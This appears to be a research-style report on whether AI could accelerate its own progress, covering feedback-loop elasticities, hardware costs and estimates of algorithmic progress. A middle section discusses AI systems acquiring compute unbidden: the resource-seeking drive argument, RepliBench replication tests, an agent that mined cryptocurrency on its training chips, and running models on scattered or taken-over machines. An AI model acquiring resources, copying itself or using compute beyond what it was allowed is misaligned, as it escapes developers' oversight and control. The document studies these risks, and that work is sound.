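Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%.

| Letter | If this rises by 1% | this rises by the letter's value, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| p | AI capability | pace of algorithmic improvement |
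| c | algorithmic efficiency | AI capability |
| f | algorithmic efficiency | pace of algorithmic improvement, apart from the effect of better AI |
| y | AI capability | economic output, or one firm's revenue |
| t | training compute | AI capability |
| d | data | AI capability |
| x | experiment compute | pace of algorithmic improvement |
| n | inference compute | pace of algorithmic improvement |

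The software loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms, needs no purchases and is the only loop left if y is zero. Training purchases create another loop, in which more capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for training compute and data that raise capability again. This loop could continue with no new algorithms. The extra output also funds research purchases, which cover experiments and running AI researchers. The division by 1 − f accounts for how past algorithmic progress affects the search for more. The smaller f is, the more past progress has used up the easy ideas, and the weaker the loops through algorithms are.

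For example, suppose p is 0.3, f is 0.5, y is 0.25, c and t are both 1, d is 0, and x and n together equal 0.4. The software loop then contributes 0.6, training purchases 0.25 and research purchases 0.2, for a total of 1.05. Progress would accelerate, but it would slow down if the supply of chips were fixed, because the software loop alone contributes less than 1.

The formula assumes that new compute and data rise in proportion to output, so that twice the money buys twice as many new chips, but this doesn't hold during shortages. If doubling the money added only 50% more chips, both kinds of purchase would contribute a little under 60% as much, and the total in the example would fall to about 0.86. A shortage of memory chips could therefore turn acceleration into slowdown even if the AI system stayed the same.

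Nobody has good estimates for most of these numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating the full condition to future work. The value of y depends greatly on whose output it describes. Suppose that each year training compute grows fivefold, better algorithms triple effective compute on top of that, and an AI firm's revenue triples. If better AI caused all the revenue growth, y would be about 0.4 for that firm. This is probably too high, since some of the growth comes from people discovering existing models.

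For the whole economy, y is far smaller. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If effective compute kept growing 15-fold a year during that time, y would be about 0.001. So the economic loop currently consists almost entirely of money moving to AI firms, and it can't keep growing that way once those firms are a large part of the economy.

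Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also simulated AI fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the model became infinite within six years. That figure depends on the parameters they chose, and real growth would hit physical limits long before becoming infinite. The simulation is more useful for showing that a little automation in other sectors can add a lot to the effect of automating software research, because the feedback loops strengthen one another.

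### Whether growth makes hardware costlier

An older argument is that a growing AI system will find each further addition of hardware and data harder to get. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a formula in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If optimisation power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that if recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows at a roughly steady pace.

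Benthall then looks at how a system could get better at making predictions. It can calculate more accurately until its calculations are exact, and faster up to the speed of its hardware. It can improve its initial assumptions about the world only with evidence from outside. To predict better, a system will therefore mostly need faster hardware and more informative data. If these cost more to find and acquire as the system grows, Benthall concludes, an intelligence explosion may be very unlikely, though he says this is "not a decisive argument".

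So far, computing power has become cheaper even as developers have bought far more chips, partly because their spending gave chip designers a reason to make better ones. According to Epoch AI's data, an A100 cost $12,000 and its successor, the H100, cost $25,000. But an A100 has less than a third of the H100's computing power, so matching one H100 took about $38,000 worth of A100s.

Benthall's argument is stronger when applied to the cost of each improvement than to the price of each chip. Cunningham and colleagues note that capability has risen roughly with the logarithm of training compute. Equal gains therefore require multiplying compute by the same factor each time. The price of compute has fallen by less than that factor, so each new model costs more than the last even though its chips provide more compute for the money.

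Improvement can still accelerate when costs rise. If a system's effort doubles while resistance rises by half, it improves faster than before. AI firms' revenue has so far grown threefold a year, while the cost of leading supercomputers, one of their main expenses, has grown 1.9-fold. The shortages of 2025 show that this could change if demand grows faster than factories can expand. It is harder to tell whether data is getting more expensive, because AI companies publish very little about what they spend on it.

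### Computing power that an AI system obtains for itself

People decide what to buy in all of these cases, but an AI system might also try to get computing power without being told to. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources. With more computers, a system whose goal is to prove theorems can try more proofs, and a system whose goal is to win at chess can search more moves. Bostrom similarly argues that agents with very different final goals would want to acquire resources.

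The argument that AI systems will seek more resources holds only if more resources would help, getting them is worth the effort and risk, and nothing in the system's goals counts against taking them. A system that really aims to solve a problem for at most $300 has no reason to take over a data centre. The argument is therefore a reason to expect that systems pursuing a goal without limits will tend to seek resources, but we can't infer from it how strong that tendency is in any particular trained model, or whether the model could act on it.

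An AI system might get computing power legally, by earning money to pay for it. On Ord's figures, GPT-5 was far cheaper than a human engineer for 45-minute programming tasks (about $10 against $90), but not for two-hour ones. An agent could in principle fund itself with the shorter tasks, but its customers could rent the same model, so competition would push its price down towards $10. Customers also have to check the work. If that takes 20 minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour, it adds $40 to the cost of every attempt, including failed ones.

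Even a successful agent would grow slowly by the standards of AI companies. At New Carlisle's prices, a profit of $1 million a year would pay for the equivalent of 20 H100s. If the agent somehow obtained 1,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would take about 16 years at full speed to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates went into training xAI's Grok 4. The same chips could run many copies of an existing model, so extra inference is a much more realistic goal for a rogue or self-supporting agent than training a better successor from scratch.

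The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench in 2025 to test whether AI models can obtain money and computing power, copy a model's weights, run the copy on another machine and keep it running. The institute tested five models on 20 groups of tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the groups, and on nine of the groups when given only the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

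The institute concluded that these models were not yet a credible threat. A model has to complete every step, so one weak step can stop it. If it had an 80% chance at each of three steps and a 10% chance at the fourth, it would succeed about 5% of the time. But success on the institute's replication tests has risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, and newer models are likely to do better. The tests don't measure whether a model becomes more capable after copying itself.

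Around the start of 2026, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an AI agent in training had, without any instruction to do so, used some of the chips assigned to it to mine cryptocurrency. This is good evidence that a trained agent can use computing power in ways its developers never intended, but it isn't evidence of self-improvement. The mining took chips away from training, which if anything slowed the agent's development, and the researchers reported no sign that the agent used the chips or any proceeds to become more capable. Similarly, an agent that gains unauthorized access to computers becomes more capable only if it uses them to train, experiment or reason for longer.

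### What scattered machines could do

Computers that an agent rented in various places, or took over, would probably be far apart and have slow connections. This matters most for training, because machines that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, produces about 200 gigabytes of updates at every step. Sending them takes about four seconds over a fast data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second, but 27 minutes over a one-gigabit internet connection.

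Machines can avoid much of this delay by working separately for a while before combining their results. In 2023, Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method matched ordinary training on small language models while communicating 500 times less. That would cut the 27 minutes to an average of about three seconds per step. Prime Intellect used a similar approach in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers across three continents. Training it took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 8,000 times less than Epoch's figure for Grok 4. Training over slow links is therefore possible, but nobody has publicly shown that it works for the largest models.

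Running a large model also becomes slow when its chips are far apart. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills the memory of 13 H100s. If each H100 were in a different place, with a 50-millisecond delay between one and the next, every token would take about two-thirds of a second and a 1,000-token answer about 11 minutes. The machines could work on other questions in the meantime, so total output would fall less than speed.

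Machines making independent attempts at a problem hardly need to communicate. A thousand scattered machines could each run a small model on the same mathematical problem and report back only if they found a proof. They could also each test a different idea for training a small model. An agent with machines like these would gain most on problems that a small model can occasionally solve and a reliable program can check.

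## Dividing measured progress between algorithms and computing power

AI developers have bought more chips and improved their programs at the same time, so nobody has seen how fast AI would advance with only one of the two. Researchers estimate how much each contributed by choosing a level of capability and finding how much training compute successive models needed to reach it. They attribute any drop in the compute needed to better algorithms, a term that here covers everything except the quantity of compute, including better training data.

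Effective compute is physical compute times algorithmic efficiency, so the yearly growth factors multiply and their logarithms add. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of a range Epoch AI gave in 2024, and algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold. The natural logarithms of 4.5 and 3 are 1.50 and 1.10, which add up to 2.60, so algorithms account for 1.10 out of 2.60, or 42% of the growth. In general,

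algorithms' share = ln(algorithmic factor) / [ln(algorithmic factor) + ln(compute factor)].

Algorithms account for 21% of measured progress if they improve 1.5-fold a year, and 60% if they improve tenfold. Published estimates span more than this range, so they don't establish whether algorithms or chips have contributed more.

### Estimates from threefold to tenfold a year

Most later work starts from an estimate of about threefold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered data on about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They considered only pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Their starting point was a formula for how the loss falls as a model gets more weights (N) and more training text (D):

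loss = a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ.

The researchers then assumed that better algorithms make each weight and each word of text slightly more effective every year, and looked for the yearly increases that best fitted the data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so multiplying the two increases gives the yearly saving in compute.

By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or improved 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3). A later calculation with updated data widened the interval for the yearly improvement to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold, according to Epoch AI.

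From 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Algorithms again account for 42% of the growth in effective compute. But no pair of models in the data shows a saving near 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in prediction itself, and attributed only 5–40% of it to algorithms.

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the formula will overstate the effect of compute and understate algorithmic progress. The error can also go the other way. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, called this objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". On a logarithmic scale,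 growing nine times slower would reduce threefold annual growth to about 13% a year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the contributions of algorithms and computing power using METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Unlike the loss, the horizon also reflects post-training, the later stages of training that use methods such as reinforcement learning. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Within a family, ten times as much training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

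From 2019 to 2025, the best models' horizons doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. If horizons rose with compute at the rate seen within the families, compute would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to produce this growth alone. If compute actually grew 4.5-fold a year, algorithms must have contributed as much as a further threefold increase in compute would have, approximately. Whitfill and colleagues used their own growth figures and got a factor of 3.5, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37.

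A third estimate combines many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.30 came from something other than extra training compute. To convert this into a saving in compute, the researchers needed to know how much capability rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same. They called this slope k and estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models. Then

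yearly saving = e^(0.30/k).

With the average k of 0.168, the saving is about sixfold. But k varied from 0.12 to 0.20 between families, and the same gain of 0.30 units corresponds to a 12-fold saving if k is 0.12 and a 4.5-fold saving if k is 0.20. With the uncertainty in the trend as well, the plausible range runs from no saving to a 50-fold saving.

Other ways of analysing the same data also gave very different results. Estimating k from all the models with known training compute gave a yearly saving of 2.7-fold. That figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have more compute and better algorithms, so the estimate of k includes some of the benefit of the algorithms. A regression on compute and release date together gave a 20-fold saving.

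Direct comparisons of individual models gave estimates from twofold to 400-fold, and such comparisons can be badly wrong over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month for a year would compound to about 240 million-fold.

In February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho based this judgement on the earlier estimates and a few case studies, and says it might change from day to day. One case study compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025 that used about the same training compute and did much better on a test of general knowledge. The comparison suggests an improvement of two- to fivefold a year.

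### Catching up with a model that already exists

The highest estimates are for a different quantity, the rate at which the compute needed for a capability falls once some model has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates this rate using an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several levels on the index, the researcher drew a line through the models that successively reached it with less compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average, rounded to 60 in the title.

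The lines ranged from a twofold fall a year to one of about 30,000-fold, so the average is a poor guide to any particular level. In the discussion below the full post, a critic suggested that the result was due to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Without them, the median was still 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. Overall, the researcher expected a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

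Developers can catch up quickly partly because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. This 33-fold reduction leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and the two models together took 103% of that amount.

For self-improvement on fixed hardware, the rate at the frontier matters more than the catch-up rate. A company whose best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train may be able to distil it into an equally good model with much less compute. That frees chips for other work, but distillation doesn't give the company a way to get a better model from the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

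| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly improvement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss after pretraining | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2–37 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | scores on 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1–50 (range) |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's guess | all stages of training | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) |
| MIRI | catching up, on ten benchmarks | 16- to 60-fold | 2–200 (80%, for next year) |

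### What counts as an algorithm

Estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher than those based on the loss. One reason is that developers can choose training data that resembles the tests, which raises scores more than it improves the prediction of ordinary text. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing models' scores on benchmarks that leading developers report with their scores on benchmarks that those developers don't report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference could be due to chance.

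Benchmark scores also include the effect of longer reasoning. If a model scores higher because it writes 30 times as much before it answers, its training compute hasn't changed, so the method counts the whole gain as algorithmic progress, even though each answer takes more compute.

Data may explain even more of the difference. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and at tenfold a year DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient. Anson Ho doubts that changes in the models' design could account for that much, and thinks most of the improvement may have come from better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* can't separate better design from better data, because a model that learns more from each word looks the same in its measurements as one trained on better text.

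Estimates that leave out better data are much lower. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant. The 700-fold saving in reaching GPT-2's loss since 2019 equals about 2.5-fold a year.

Whether training data would keep improving on fixed hardware depends on its source. AI companies pay people billions of dollars to produce some of the better data, and larger models generate much of the rest. A self-improving system could write its own training data, but this would take chips away from training and experiments.

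The measured rate also depends on which older algorithm is used as the baseline, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same series of models can appear to improve exponentially against one baseline and not at all against another.

### What falling prices show

Prices provide evidence even when developers keep their training compute secret. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price per token fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or more than 3.3-fold a year. But prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or sellers accept smaller profits, even if algorithms don't improve.

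Suppose the price of an answer of a given quality falls from $1.00 to $0.10 in a year. If the cost of computation fell by a factor of 1.35 and sellers cut their prices from twice their costs to 1.25 times their costs, these two changes account for a factor of about 2.2 of the decline. Only the remaining factor of 4.6 can come from better algorithms.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, tries to remove both effects. It uses only open models, which any company can download and offer to customers, so competition should keep profits low throughout. It then divides out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement is around threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post that quotes the result. The post lists this figure alongside the estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* and a guess of about fourfold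 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because prices mainly reflect the cost of running a model, not of training it. Suppose a developer halves a model's size, trains it on four times as much text and gets the same performance. Training now takes twice as much compute, but each answer takes half as much. Algorithms would seem twice as efficient if measured by price but half as efficient if measured by training compute.

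### Compute that developers don't disclose

All the estimates based on training compute lack reliable data on most leading closed models, because developers rarely say how much compute they used. Researchers have to leave those models out or guess. MIRI's data, for example, had no good compute figure for OpenAI's o1, which would otherwise have been the first model at Grok 3's level and may have needed less compute than Grok 3.

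An omission like this can make progress look much faster than it was. Suppose that, among models with known compute, the first to reach some level took 10²⁶ FLOP and another took 10²⁵ a year later, an apparent tenfold saving. If a closed model had already reached that level with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of the year, the true saving was only threefold. Missing models can also hide progress if a closed model later reached the level with less compute than the best open one.

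Developers publish even less about compute for post-training. If a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining and outsiders count only the pretraining, its algorithms will look up to twice as efficient as they are. Leaving out the compute used to generate training data also makes algorithms look better than they are. More benchmarks wouldn't correct these errors, because benchmarks don't measure how much compute a developer used.

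Cunningham and colleagues list the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns those companies could help resolve. According to Tadepalli, knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, compared with only 24% for knowing everything else in his model.

### Time horizons if compute grows more slowly

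Slower growth in compute might also slow algorithmic progress, and Whitfill and colleagues assume it would. In their model, researchers find new algorithms by running experiments, and the pace of discovery depends only on the supply of experiment compute.

If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then after a short adjustment

growth of the time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of compute,

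where all growth rates are logarithmic. The number e, about 0.45, is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The number r is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of experiment compute. The 1 stands for the direct effect of training compute and the r for its indirect effect through better algorithms. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

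The slowdown would be smaller if algorithms kept improving threefold a year regardless of compute. Halving the growth of compute would then slow the growth of effective compute by only 29%. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers help improve algorithms, and the growth of the horizon slowed by about 45%.

To estimate the practical effect, they used OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute up to 2030. These imply that compute will grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. On the old trend, AI would complete half of all month-long tasks by 2029, but with the projected slowdown it would do so in 2033. For an 80% success rate on such tasks, the delay is seven years. Longer tasks and higher success rates take longer to reach, so more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown begins.

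The data showed signs that, at the highest levels of compute, each further increase lengthens the horizon by less than the one before. Allowing for this raises the predicted delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. On the other hand, the forecast uses a doubling time of seven months, the slow end of the four-to-seven-month range that Tadepalli gives for leading models. If the faster pace is right, both the trend dates and the delayed dates should be earlier.

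The forecast's main model also assumes that extra research labour, human or AI, has no effect, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. The forecast therefore can't be evidence that such an explosion won't happen. Past growth rates alone can't test the assumption, because algorithms and compute improved together throughout the period.

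## Why many algorithmic gains depend on scale

Effective compute is a reliable measure only if a better algorithm cuts the compute needed by the same factor in training runs of every size. If a developer adopts an algorithm that saves a larger factor in larger runs and then keeps buying more chips, it will appear to get more efficient every year even if its algorithms never improve again. Estimates of algorithmic progress will then include part of the gain from the extra chips.

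### How one idea can look like steady progress

Suppose an old training method's error falls as C^−0.05 and a new method's as C^−0.06, where C is training compute as a multiple of the amount at which the two methods do equally well. At C = 1,000, the new method has cut the error to 66% of its starting value. The old method needs C = 4,000 to do the same. The compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which compute would have to rise for the old method to match the new one, is therefore 4. For any C, the two errors are equal when

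(old method's compute)^−0.05 = C^−0.06.

The old method therefore needs C^1.2 compute to match the new method at C, so the gain is C^1.2 / C = C^0.2. At a million times the starting compute, the gain is about 16-fold.

A company that switched methods once and then multiplied its training compute by 4.5 each year would appear to improve its algorithms by 35% a year, even though they had not changed since the switch. The apparent improvement would stop if its compute stopped growing.

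The size of the gain also depends on whether it is measured from the old method's compute or the new method's. Gundlach and colleagues use the old method's, which makes the gain in this example about 3 at a thousand times the starting compute and 10 at a million times.

### Removing one innovation at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues try to trace the sources of the 22,000-fold saving in compute that earlier researchers had inferred from the historical trend. They began with ablations on a modern transformer with only 3.6 million weights, removing one innovation at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

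Going back to an older activation function (the formula that turns an artificial neuron's input into its output) raised the compute needed by 17%, and going back to an older way of encoding word order raised it by 44%. Rescaling the numbers after each layer's main operations instead of before them raised it by 87%. Changing the schedule for the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights, changed it by less than 5%.

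Multiplying the estimates together implies that a transformer without these improvements would need 3.55 times as much compute. When the team trained one, it needed only 1.33 times as much. They explain that the parts of a model suit one another, so an old part does worse in a new model than among other old parts. However, comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a figure of 2.7, so the combined gain may be closer to the product of the separate gains than the main comparison suggests.

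An LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before transformers, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. The team didn't test better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the model for each token. Adding published estimates for these brings the total gain to 76-fold, which is still about 290 times too small.

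### Transformers and the Chinchilla correction

The team found much of the missing factor by training both kinds of network at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to about 29 million weights. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reduce the loss to zero. After the team subtracted the unavoidable part, the remaining loss fell with compute C as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers. By the algebra of the worked example, the transformer's advantage grows roughly as C^0.39, or 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The transformer without the later improvements had an exponent of −0.089, so most of the difference in exponents came from the original switch from LSTMs to transformers.

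The other large gain came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. Two years later, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that the text should grow about as fast as the model. If compute rises a hundredfold, Kaplan's rule makes the model 29 times as large and the text 3.5 times as long. The corrected rule makes the model about 8 times as large and the text about 12.5 times as long.

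Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's formula for the loss to calculate the saving, without running new experiments. By their calculation, the saving is only 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7-fold at 10²³.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the assumed budget of a leading training run in 2023, switching to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. Together they give a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. That is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain, and better data or untested innovations could explain the difference.

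Algorithmic efficiency thus improved about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023 for a developer at the frontier. For someone who used 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout, it might have improved only about 20-fold in total, or 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than chips improved.

The measured rate also depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a mixture-of-experts design halves the compute a transformer needs at any scale. Compared with LSTMs, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63% more efficient each year. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same series stays twice as efficient every year. Projecting the 63% rate forward therefore predicts gains that a developer who already uses transformers will not get.

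Most published estimates don't account for this problem. For example, Ho and colleagues found a sixfold yearly reduction in the training compute needed on 38 benchmarks, but they assumed that better algorithms add the same amount of capability whatever the amount of training compute. They left testing that assumption to future work.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result for 2023 extends their curve by a factor of more than 100,000 in compute, and a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the result. If the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP stayed as measured, the total saving would be 485-fold with a 25% smaller difference between the two exponents and 35,860-fold with a 25% larger one. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the gain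 across that range, so the finding that a few changes dominate is more certain than the size of the total saving.

LSTMs may also scale better than these experiments suggest. Researchers spent years finding the best settings for large transformers, but few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Epoch AI gives the scale-dependence argument considerable weight but doesn't consider it proven, partly because the pattern might change at larger scales. It adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependence does.

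The paper could also understate how much depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but both are far above the constant factor of 2.

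### Gains that shrink in larger runs

A new method can also lose its advantage as compute grows. Suppose it initially matches the old method with half the compute, but its error falls as C^−0.05, where C is compute, while the old method's falls as C^−0.06. The advantage would disappear after a 64-fold increase in compute.

The speedup from a new optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, can also depend on the model's size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers after tuning each one carefully. The best was only modestly faster than AdamW, the usual choice, and the speedup fell to 1.1-fold in models with 1.2 billion weights. Many of the larger gains claimed in earlier papers came from comparing a well-tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned old one.

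*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the optimizers Lion and Signum could beat AdamW at training small models when each training step used a lot of text. They lost that advantage on a model with 720 million weights, where two other new optimizers did best.

Filtering out bad training data may also stop helping. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

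### The compute needed to find an improvement

Researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations that developers used in pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the compute for all the models its researchers had trained, and noted the speed of their hardware.

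The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Eight H100s at full speed could repeat them all in under an hour and a half. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation. They were faster ways of doing mathematically equivalent operations, so they could be tested without training a whole model. But they could still require many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for splitting the training of a large model across chips, was developed on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

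Among algorithmic innovations that took a significant amount of compute to develop, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. Compute per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

Barnett then estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. The catalogue leaves out failed experiments and most later tests at larger scale, so developing the innovations took more compute than it shows. But researchers under a cap would have used compute more sparingly, and those limited to eight chips could have run them for longer.

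The count also gives every innovation equal weight. According to Gundlach and colleagues' figures, two changes produced most of the gain, so half of the innovations could have produced nearly all of it or very little.

### Cheap to find, valuable at scale

The transformer took little compute to find because it already did better than LSTMs in small tests. Forethought, using an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, estimates its advantage at about 6-fold with 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold with 10¹⁷. A team with one machine could have noticed a difference that large, although most of the benefit went to developers who later trained much bigger models.

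The Chinchilla correction was much harder to find. Small experiments would hardly have revealed it, since even at 10²⁰ FLOP it reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that researchers took so long to find it partly because it mattered little until training runs became huge, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs.

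Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may do worse in small runs but better in large ones. Researchers limited to small tests would discard them. Other ideas make sense only once models are large. Epoch AI thinks that training GPT-2 on human feedback, or training it to reason at length, would probably have been a waste of time.

### What a program on one machine could gain

A program confined to one machine can still do large training runs if it has enough time and the model fits in memory. Eight H100s at full speed would perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about 19 days, so the program could get the full saving Gundlach and colleagues calculate for 2023. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount Barnett's trend gives for the median innovation in 2028, would take them about four years.

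Once the program has fixed the length of its runs, switching to an algorithm that scales better brings a single gain, and every later gain requires a new idea. Forethought estimates from the earlier version's figures that between 2017 and 2025 algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient for developers whose compute kept growing (doubling about every 7 months), but only 155 times as efficient at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP (doubling about every 13 months). Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from adopting the transformer, which a program that already uses transformers can't do again.

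Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute T times algorithmic quality A until A reaches T, after which better algorithms add nothing. If T is fixed at 100, capability can rise to 10,000 but no further until the developer gets more compute.

They also suggest that the past may be a poor guide, because researchers who expected more compute each year may have favoured ideas that suit large runs. A self-improving program with fixed hardware might instead look for ways to make better use of small runs, as some academic researchers already do. The NanoGPT speedrun gives this argument some support, though its contestants copied many of their techniques from researchers who had more hardware.

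Better data might also help a program on one machine. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, combining publicly available model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer designs improved it 3.7-fold. Changing both together improved it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, well below the 44-fold product of the two separate gains.

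Patel and Han think better model designs have helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, because they prevent instability and memory shortages. A program that never trains larger models would gain little from such improvements. It could test ways of filtering its text automatically, but filtering a fixed collection can bring only limited improvement.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) used a broader measure of capability and found the largest gains below the frontier. The compute needed to reach modest capability fell by up to 8,000-fold. At the frontier, improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed only 7.5-fold, while the compute used grew nearly 5,000-fold. Better data and distillation from larger models could explain why small models gained so much more in this study than in the Gundlach experiments, which tested neither.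 If distillation explains much of the difference, a program on one machine could make the same gains only by using a larger model that someone else had trained.

Forethought argues that scale dependence could raise or lower expectations of progress on constant compute. Past progress at a fixed scale was slower than the usual estimates imply, which is a reason to expect less progress. But if different algorithms are worthwhile at each scale, the gains available at one scale are weak evidence of those available at another. A program with 10³² FLOP for each training run might find many improvements that would be useless at 10²⁷.

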